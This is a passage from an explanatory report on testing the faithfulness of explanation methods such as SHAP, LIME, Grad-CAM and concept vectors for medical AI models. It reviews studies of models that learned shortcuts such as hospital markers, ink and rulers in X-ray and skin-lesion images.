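1. Measure the probe's accuracy on new images, then train a second probe on the first one's false positives. If the second does nearly as well, the accuracy says little about whether the CAV represents the concept.
2. Look at the images, and the regions within them, that match the CAV most closely. A CAV for a feature of a skin lesion should not depend on the edge of the photograph.
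3. Compare the CAV's direction with those of related and opposite concepts, and with a CAV for the same concept made from another hospital's images.
4. Compute scores in several layers and report all of them, including any that disagree.
5. Repeat the analysis with new random images and new concept images. Report the spread of the scores and how many derivatives are too close to zero to have a reliable sign.
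6. Insert an artefact that was absent from the training data into some test images, and make it more common in one diagnosis. If its importance rises with that correlation while the network stays the same, the method is measuring the audit data.
7. Check how strongly the concept is correlated with the diagnosis and with other concepts in the audit images, and balance the images where possible. With ICON, report the unexplained share as well.
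8. Change the concept itself. Edit the image and run the network again, or retrain the network on data in which the concept no longer predicts the diagnosis. Editing the image is the most direct test of whether the trained network uses the concept, provided that the edit changes nothing else.

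## Faithfulness: testing an explanation against the model

Editing an image and running the network again can show whether a concept affects the output. Most tests of SHAP, LIME and heatmaps similarly change the input, the model or the training data in a way that should have a predictable result if the explanation is faithful. Testers cannot check the explanation against a known correct answer, because anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need a method to estimate them, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

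### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018), a paper on an explanation method for images, proposed two tests that researchers still use widely. The deletion test removes parts of the image, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and records the model's output after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. The insertion test adds the parts to a blank image in the same order. The output should rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

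The invented pneumonia model from the first section, which relied only on a metal marker, illustrates the calculation. Suppose the marker is in one of the X-ray's ten patches. The model's output is 0.40 with the marker and 0.05 without it.

| Position of the marker's patch in the ranking | Area under the deletion curve | Area under the insertion curve |
|---|---|---|
| First (the faithful heatmap) | 0.068 | 0.383 |
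| Random, on average | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Last | 0.383 | 0.068 |

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two results by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give the faithful heatmap a score of 0.315.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp heatmaps that pick out a few important regions, while insertion favours more diffuse ones, whose secondary information helps the model recover from a blank image. The paper presents deletion as preferable because its early steps stay close to the original image, while insertion starts from a picture unlike any real one.

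### What replaces a deleted patch

Both tests assume that removing a patch only takes away information. But most networks need a value for every pixel, so the tester has to replace the removed pixels with other values.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. Their network classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test with four kinds of replacement. These are the areas under the curve for a random order and for the two best methods:

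| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dark value | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Very bright value | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| None (the network skips the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changed depending on the replacement used. But the gaps between the top two methods are smaller than the margins of error, so the results for the random order are more informative. With very dark patches, a random order did almost as well as the best methods. The dark value was outside the range found in the test scans, and such patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are placed. A tester who used only this replacement could wrongly conclude that none of the methods worked.

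Skipping the patch avoids the problem but only works with transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. For other networks, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes a trade-off between removing as much information as possible and keeping the image similar to the training data. The same difficulty arises with tabular data, where replacing one blood result can create an unrealistic patient record. Repeating the test with several replacements, and including a random removal order each time, shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement.

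The deletion test can also fail when the model is too confident. In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect pneumonia on 50 to 1,000 chest X-rays of children. With 1,000 X-rays, the network's confidence was 0.9999, and the deletion scores for Grad-CAM and a gradient-based form of SHAP were within 0.0003 of zero. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 20% of pixels barely changed the output, so even a good explanation would have scored near zero.

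Measuring the change in log-odds would reduce this problem. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 is small, but it halves the log-odds, from 9.2 to 4.6.

### Two markers with the same signal

Many tests on text and health records replace the full curve with two numbers:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top features alone)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the patient. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, meaning that removing the top features lowers the output a lot, and low sufficiency, meaning that those features alone nearly reproduce the original output.

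Both numbers can mislead when features duplicate each other. Suppose markers A and B always rise together, and a model outputs 1 if either is abnormal and 0 if both are normal. It ignores two other tests, C and D. Both markers are abnormal in one patient and normal in the reference patient.

The first marker SHAP adds raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each marker 0.5. But deleting either A or B alone leaves the output at 1 because the other marker is still abnormal, so a tester who deletes one feature at a time would conclude that neither marker matters.

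Now compare the correct ranking with one that puts B last:

| Ranking | Outputs as the features are deleted | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| A, C, D, B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The deletion curve shows the second ranking's mistake, but the insertion curve does not, because A alone is enough to restore the output. If the tester looks only at the top feature, both rankings have a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst result here, and a sufficiency of 0, the best. None of these tests measures the size of the attributions. An explanation that gave A 0.9 and B 0.1 would rank the features in the same order as the correct one and so get the same scores.

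The credit of 0.5 and the lack of effect are both correct because they measure different things. Rizzo and colleagues separate an explanation into evidence, which comes from the model, and the interpretation a person gives it. The value of 0.5 is sound evidence about how SHAP divides the credit, but it would be wrong to interpret it as meaning that the output would have been half as high without marker A. Deleting the correlated features together would show that the pair matters.

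### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues showed that deleting pixels can lower a network's accuracy largely because the altered images differ from those it was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a standard collection of photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs.

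The ROAR test (remove and retrain) replaces the pixels an explanation ranks highest with the average colour in every training and test image. After each removal, it trains a new network from scratch and measures that network's accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation. Three common methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random order. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps did much better. The study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, so the test takes a lot of computing.

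Another drawback is that the retrained network is not the one being explained. In the earlier kidney example, the model used only marker 1, so a faithful explanation would identify that marker. If the tester removed it and retrained the model, the new model could use the closely correlated marker 2 and lose little accuracy, so the faithful explanation would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features have been removed.

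*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels. For instance, if a heatmap highlights the right lung mainly in patients with pneumonia, a gap there suggests the diagnosis.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports another weakness in ROAR. Blurring the heatmaps before running ROAR improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the heatmap and so cannot add information about the model.

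The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can often make up for scattered missing pixels but not for a large hole. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neither pattern used any information about a model. A coarse heatmap could therefore do better in ROAR than a detailed one without being more faithful.

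### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. They recomputed the heatmap at each stage. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change substantially once the learned weights are gone.

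A second test randomises the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If an explanation method gave the same heatmaps for a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses as for one trained on the true diagnoses, it could not be explaining the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

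Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backprop discards negative values when it computes the gradient. Its heatmaps and those from Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the weights did, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

The Integrated Gradients heatmap of a bird still looked like the bird after the learned weights in many layers had been replaced with random ones. But the positive and negative scores stopped matching the original ones as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone comparing the heatmaps by eye could easily miss. The outline remained visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies its gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, which carries the shape of the image into the heatmap.

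Failing the weight test is a serious warning for anyone who wants to know what a network has learned. Passing it is much weaker evidence, because even a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would produce a different picture once the weights were randomised.

Whether a method fails can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. This is probably because a map that follows the outlines will highlight a single object whatever the model's weights are, but can highlight the wrong object when there is more than one.

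### Planting a known signal

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also uses pictures for which the correct explanation is known in advance. The researchers trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape in the same pictures. The heatmaps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The captions used to test TCAV and the simulated images used to test ICON follow the same principle.

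Planted signals can also be used to check the faithfulness tests themselves. Hooker and colleagues created data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. When they deleted features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

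A hospital could build a similar test for chest X-rays by adding a small marker to a randomly chosen half of the images and training a network to identify the marked images. Nothing else would predict the label, so a network that succeeded on new X-rays would have to use the marker, and a faithful heatmap should highlight it. Removing the marker and running the network again would confirm that the output depended on it.

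The labels need to be random because, if the engineer kept the real diagnoses and made the marker more common among sick patients, the network might use both the marker and the lungs, and nobody would know how much it relied on each. An explanation method that passes this test may still fail on a disease that spreads through both lungs, because a small, sharp marker is easier to highlight.

### Why a radiologist's outline cannot settle the matter

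Many medical studies compare heatmaps with outlines that radiologists drew around the disease. A common measure of overlap is the intersection over union, the area inside both the heatmap and the outline divided by the area inside at least one of them.

Overlap measures localisation (how well the heatmap locates the disease) and indicates plausibility, but it does not measure faithfulness. In the metal-marker example, the faulty software's heatmap would score well for the patient with pneumonia in the right lung, while the faithful heatmap would score zero.

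*ERASER* (2019) provides text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. An explanation can match these passages even if the model used other words to reach its answer.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays with pneumonia or pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse). They scored each heatmap's overlap with the diseased area from 0 to 1, where 1 means every pixel inside the area has a higher heatmap value than every pixel outside it.

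| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of the radiologists' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map is the same for every patient and uses neither the X-ray nor the classifier. It still matched or beat most of the heatmap methods, because these diseases tend to appear in similar places.

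XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, had the best score for overlap. It also had the best score for consistency, with the most similar heatmaps for two separately trained networks. But it failed the weight-randomisation test on both datasets, which is a serious reason to doubt its maps. The consistency and the failure would both be expected if the maps depended mostly on the structure of the X-ray and only slightly on the network.

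Guided Backprop passed the weight test on both datasets, although it had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. The two teams used different images and different thresholds for how much a heatmap had to change. This is another reason to treat a pass or a fail as specific to the setting in which the method was tested.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) added a human comparison in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings, and a second group drew outlines to compare with the heatmaps. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but it overlapped with the reference outlines about a quarter less than the second group did. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's low resolution may be part of the reason, since it computes a coarse grid and stretches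 it over the full X-ray.

The classifier detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices with an AUC of 0.97, but the strongest point of the heatmap was on the device in only about 36% of cases. The classifier may have relied on something other than the device, or the heatmap may have misrepresented a classifier that did use it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from poor overlap whether the model, the explanation method or both are at fault.

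In a more recent benchmark, *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined what heatmaps show when the model is wrong. They applied Integrated Gradients to three networks, including two newer designs, using VinDr-CXR, a public collection of X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around 14 findings. Even for correct predictions, no network's heatmaps had more than about 15% of their weight inside the boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on.

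Zain and colleagues then examined the false positives in which the X-ray showed a real abnormality but the network predicted the wrong one. The heatmaps concentrated on the abnormal regions 9.8% more than the chance model predicted. A reviewer who saw colour over a real abnormality could take it as support for an incorrect diagnosis. The heatmaps may still have been faithful, because a network can respond to the right region and misclassify the abnormality.

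The audit found a similar pattern in missed diagnoses. One network's heatmaps highlighted the abnormality in 51.4% of the cases it missed, including every missed case of an enlarged heart. The same network passed the weight-randomisation test, while one of the others narrowly failed it. The results cover one dataset and leave out three important findings, including pneumothorax. They are good evidence that overlap between a heatmap and an abnormality does not confirm a diagnosis, but they do not establish whether the heatmaps were faithful to the model.

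Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested heatmaps without relying on outlines in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*. They altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts identified the altered images less than 45% of the time. For one commercial prototype, the alterations lowered the AUC by 8.6% but left the heatmaps unchanged, so the heatmaps missed something that affected the model's output.

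### Six methods on hospital records

Overlap can rarely be used for health records, because nobody can mark which blood tests a correct explanation should highlight. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used comprehensiveness and sufficiency instead. Using MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, they trained three neural networks for each of three prediction tasks: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

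They explained about 1,000 samples with each method and scored the explanations by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). The table shows in how many of the nine combinations of network and task each method did better than a random ranking and better than SHAP. Chefer's method works only on networks that use attention, a mechanism for weighting parts of the input, so it has only six combinations.

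| Method | Better than random | Better than SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | – |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

SHAP and LIME both did worse than the two leading methods, which use the network's gradients. But SHAP usually beat GIM and DeepLIFT, which also use the network's internal calculations, so the study does not show that such methods are always better. Some of LIME's poor performance may be due to its having only 200 altered copies of each record, compared with the 5,000 that Ribeiro and colleagues used in their timing test.

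Even an accurate explanation can score 0 when markers are duplicates. If the tester removes only marker A, comprehensiveness is 0 and so is the combined score. Hospital records contain many near-duplicates, such as results of the same blood test on consecutive days.

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They call both methods computationally infeasible at that scale and advise against using them for neural networks in medicine. Each case would take about eight seconds with SHAP and less than two with LIME, which is slow for an audit of a whole hospital population but acceptable for one patient. The advice does not apply to tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP avoids the slow sampling.

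### A fidelity score that stayed at 0.62

An audit from August 2026 shows that a single fidelity score can be hard to interpret. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on several models, including one built with XGBoost. The models predicted one of four levels of chronic malnutrition. The data were 253 records on food security in the regions of Madagascar, not on individual patients, with 83 features such as rainfall and rice production.

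The researchers replaced the top k features with their averages and calculated:

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced)| / |f(x)|

For XGBoost with SHAP, the average was 0.620 whether they replaced 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features. With LIME, it stayed between 0.620 and 0.622.

The formula gives a high score when replacing the top features changes the model's output little, but the paper interprets a score near 1 as meaning that those features matter to the model. A score of 0.62 means that the output changed by 38% on average. For the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6%, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16%. Deletion tests usually treat a larger change as a sign that the features are more important. By that standard, SHAP had found the more important features, but the audit gave LIME the higher fidelity score.

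Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat line to overconfidence. They argue that when a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, they shift by a similar amount whichever features are removed, so the score cannot separate good explanations from bad ones.

The line would also be flat if the model depended on at most three features and both methods had found them. Replacing those three would then have the full effect and replacing another 79 would add nothing, so the result would be evidence for the explanations.

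The average may also combine two groups of records with very different scores. The model may give the same output for every record once its important features are set to average values. If 62% of the records kept their original output and 38% lost it entirely, the average would be 0.62, although no record had that score.

The audit compared SHAP and LIME only with each other, and a random ranking would have helped to separate these possibilities. If replacing three random features had also given 0.62, the order would not have mattered. A score close to 1 would have meant that SHAP and LIME had identified the features that drive the output.

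"62% fidelity" therefore means nothing without the formula behind it. It is also not comparable with LIME's local fidelity.

### When methods disagree, and when they agree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared popular methods' explanations of the same prediction by their top features, the order of those features and their signs. The explanations often differed, and data scientists tended to resolve the differences with improvised rules of thumb.

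Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier linear model, a patient with average lactate had a SHAP value of 0 for lactate, while LIME without bins would give lactate a positive coefficient. The results differ because SHAP compares the patient with the average, and LIME estimates the slope.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) looked at disagreement between models in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house prices and 27 for wine. In pairwise comparisons of these models, SHAP gave different top features 10% to 12% of the time, and LIME 3% or less.

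When SHAP ranked different features highest for two models, Spieker and colleagues changed those features and checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not the case in 76% of the comparisons for house prices and 66% for wine. Many differences between SHAP explanations therefore did not match differences in how the models responded. The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because SHAP values are not meant to predict the effect of a small change.

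LIME's greater agreement may mean that the models shared one dominant feature, or that LIME's simple models smoothed out real differences between them. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which.

Agreement between SHAP and LIME is weak evidence for a similar reason. Marginal SHAP and the default version of LIME for tables both run the model on many unrealistic records, so they can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a model uses a patient's postcode unless the other values form an impossible combination. If most of the altered records contain such combinations, both methods will assign the postcode little importance, even though the model uses it for real patients. Ralinirina and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Slack and colleagues that deliberately fooled both methods.

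A second check is more useful if it can fail in a different way from the first. To check the postcode, an auditor could find pairs of real patients who differ only in postcode, swap their postcodes and rerun the model. If the outputs change, SHAP and LIME were both wrong to indicate that the postcode has no effect.

A high stability score does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. In the Madagascar audit, SHAP on XGBoost scored 0.978 out of 1 for staying the same when the input changed slightly, the highest of any combination of explanation method and model. But an explanation that gives every feature a value of zero before and after the change also counts as perfectly stable. SHAP gave all zeros for some records, and the researchers had to add a tiny constant to each value before they could calculate the score.

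## Models that relied on the wrong signal: what explanations hid and what they revealed

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Neural networks learn shortcuts easily. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported on a model that could often correctly predict whether a patient drank beer or ate beans from a knee X-ray. It relied partly on signs of the patient's race, sex and city, and it could also identify which model of X-ray machine was used.

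The result was suspicious from the start because nobody expects a knee X-ray to show whether a patient drinks beer. An accurate pneumonia model doesn't raise the same suspicion, because pneumonia does show on a chest X-ray.

### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

The invented model that relied on a metal marker has a real counterpart. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2%), and Indiana (1.0%). A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together had these results on new X-rays:

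| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Recognising which hospital an X-ray came from cannot help a network rank patients within one hospital, but it helps a great deal when data from the two hospitals are pooled. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

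Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. This shows that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. They got better evidence by changing only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each dataset in this experiment had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

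| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on X-rays from those hospitals and the worse they did on X-rays from elsewhere. Reversing the imbalance had a similar effect. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

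The study's heatmaps explain the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia. They show which parts of an X-ray reveal where it was taken. The corners stood out, and in some X-rays so did the metal token that technicians place beside the patient.

But the token was only one of many clues to the hospital. The researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The token became visible in the heatmaps only after the researchers subtracted the average contribution of all the regions.

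In the invented example, covering the marker removed the shortcut. In X-rays from these hospitals, a network could still have identified the hospital from dozens of other regions, perhaps because of differences in image processing. A heatmap of the pneumonia network could therefore have highlighted the lungs even if the network was using the lung pixels to identify the hospital.

The researchers found another possible shortcut within Mount Sinai. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

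### COVID-19 models that used markers and shoulders

During the pandemic, many teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out which signals they relied on. By the time the work appeared in a journal in 2021, the team had audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

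The fault began with the main training set, which combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with up to 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the NIH. Every positive case came from one collection and every negative case from the other, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data had a similar drop when tested on the original collections, although their positive and negative cases came from the same region. The gap remained with simpler models. It also remained when only Spanish patients whose radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 were counted as positive, so a difference in how the collections defined the disease is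 less likely to explain it.

To see what the networks used, the researchers made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Many also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the published figures, the diaphragm or the edges of the image. The heatmap for one COVID-19 patient's X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm.

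These heatmaps raised a suspicion, which the researchers tested by swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such a large effect (p = 0.005 and p = 0.001).

The position of the shoulders was a less obvious shortcut. The shoulders tended to be at the very top of the image in the positive collection and slightly lower in the negative one. When the researchers moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners, the model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57. The heatmap highlighted the shoulders only after the move, so the map of the original X-ray gave no sign that their position mattered. The researchers found this shortcut by comparing heatmaps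 from the two collections.

They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the markers and image borders, but also the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. The diagnostic networks usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. These networks may have used both signs of the disease and the shortcuts, which would fit heatmaps that highlighted lungs and markers in the same image.

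The drop in performance on outside data showed that something was wrong, even without a heatmap, but it did not show that the networks were using the markers or the shoulders. Testing on outside data can also miss shortcuts that work in both collections. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as accurately on outside data as on their own. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both collections, for example, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19, but this conclusion is partly an inference because they did not measure how much came from shortcuts that work in both collections.

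*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found that networks could still use differences between data sources after the X-rays were cropped to the lungs. Cropping would guarantee that the heatmaps look sensible, even if a network still relied on those differences. One reason shortcuts survive cropping may be that some affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast differed between the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available collection, and a network can use such differences even when no marker or border is visible.

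In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to outline the lungs and another to diagnose the disease. The heatmaps showed that the areas that mattered to the diagnosis matched those radiologists had considered important, but further experiments found bias in the data that the heatmaps had not revealed.

### Ink and rulers beside skin lesions

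Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before they remove it, so a network can learn to associate ink with melanoma. Winkler and colleagues tested this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), using a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked photographs to leave only the lesion.

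| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Moles correctly cleared | Moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

The lesions were the same each time, so this is strong evidence that the ink raised the scores. Plain-gradient heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the ink. This supports using heatmaps, but the researchers already suspected the ink and had photographs with and without it. The network also did better on the cropped photographs than on those that never had ink. Cropping may have removed something else around the lesions that caused errors, or the closer view may have helped.

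Winkler and colleagues later repeated the test with rulers. They added scale bars from different manufacturers to photographs of the same 130 lesions, according to an abstract in Physician's Weekly. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, write that the rulers caused a bias similar to that from ink.

The commercial network's training data were private, so outsiders could not check whether ink was more common beside melanomas. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used public data instead, removing harmless lesions with ink from the training set and duplicating melanomas with ink until their own network had a similar bias. Their experiment shows that an imbalance in the training data is enough to produce the shortcut, but not that it caused the commercial network's bias.

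Some shortcuts, instead of causing false alarms, could lead a doctor to miss a cancer. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes an experiment by Nauta and colleagues, who trained a network on data in which coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions. Adding a patch to photographs of malignant lesions significantly increased the number of wrong diagnoses.

A heatmap can also highlight an object that the network hardly uses. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin diagnosis, reports that Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner of photographs. The paper attributes this to the ruler's sharp edges, and its software sets the attribution in that corner to zero. This makes sense if Grad-CAM++ is only reacting to edges. But if the network does use the ruler, zeroing the attribution hides the evidence without changing the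 network. Removing the ruler from the photographs and running the network again would show whether its output depends on the ruler.

The suspicion is reasonable because *CAMEO* also cites a study by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the photographs.

### Concept vectors that led to the ink

Someone had thought to look for most of the shortcuts above. In February 2026, Janizek and colleagues used their visual concept ranking, with its list of about 20,000 words, to search for unexpected shortcuts in large multimodal models, which give written answers to questions about images.

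The main task was to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that a commercial model, ChatGPT-4o, was about equally accurate on light and dark skin when it received only the question. When the prompt also contained examples with answers, accuracy rose on dark skin and fell on light skin. The ranking requires access to a model's gradients, which commercial companies do not provide, so Janizek and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an open model and found it in OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

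They ranked the concepts separately for light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt. "Tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" or both were among the leading concepts for malignancy in all four rankings except the one for light skin with examples. The photographs that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple ink. Purpura and petechiae are small bleeds under the skin, so a dermatologist who read only the list could have taken the result as a sign of clinical reasoning.

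From this, the researchers predicted that ink would raise the model's probability of malignancy in three of the settings but not for light skin with examples. To test this, they generated pictures of plain skin with another AI model, drew blue and purple dots on them and ran OpenFlamingo again. The results matched the prediction in all four settings.

That is good evidence for the method, because the prediction included a case where ink should have no effect. But the pictures were artificial, so the test does not show how much ink would change the diagnosis of a real lesion. It also does not prove that the change in the model's use of ink caused the change in accuracy.

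In a larger version of the model, OpenFlamingo-4B, words such as "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the probability of malignancy. The matching photographs showed faces, necks and scalps. Janizek and colleagues compared generated pictures that had these backgrounds with pictures of plain skin, and the model gave the former significantly lower probabilities of malignancy. This is a weaker test than drawing dots on a picture, because the whole background changed, but it still supports their warning that the model could miss cancers on some parts of the body. This problem would have been hard to see in a heatmap, since the body part takes up most of the photograph.

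The researchers also used a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", and the best-matching X-rays showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. They call wiring an obvious shortcut, because a wire shows that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

The ranking provides hypotheses to test. In the tests on artificial images, the correlation between a concept's score and its measured effect was 0.53, which leaves room for many errors. The method also handles position poorly, so it might have missed the shoulders in the COVID-19 X-rays.

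### Traces of treatment in images and health records

Ink and wires are both traces of a decision a doctor has already made. Zech and colleagues give chest tubes as another example. Doctors use them to treat a pneumothorax, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube. A network that learned to detect tubes could do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, so testing it at other hospitals would not expose the problem. The network would fail in the emergency department, where patients have not yet had a tube and need the diagnosis most.

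Health records contain many traces of doctors' decisions, and SHAP can make a model's reliance on them look medically sound. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and the database stores a 0 for everyone else. A model predicts a 30% risk of sepsis for any patient with a lactate result, whether high or normal, and 5% for a patient without one.

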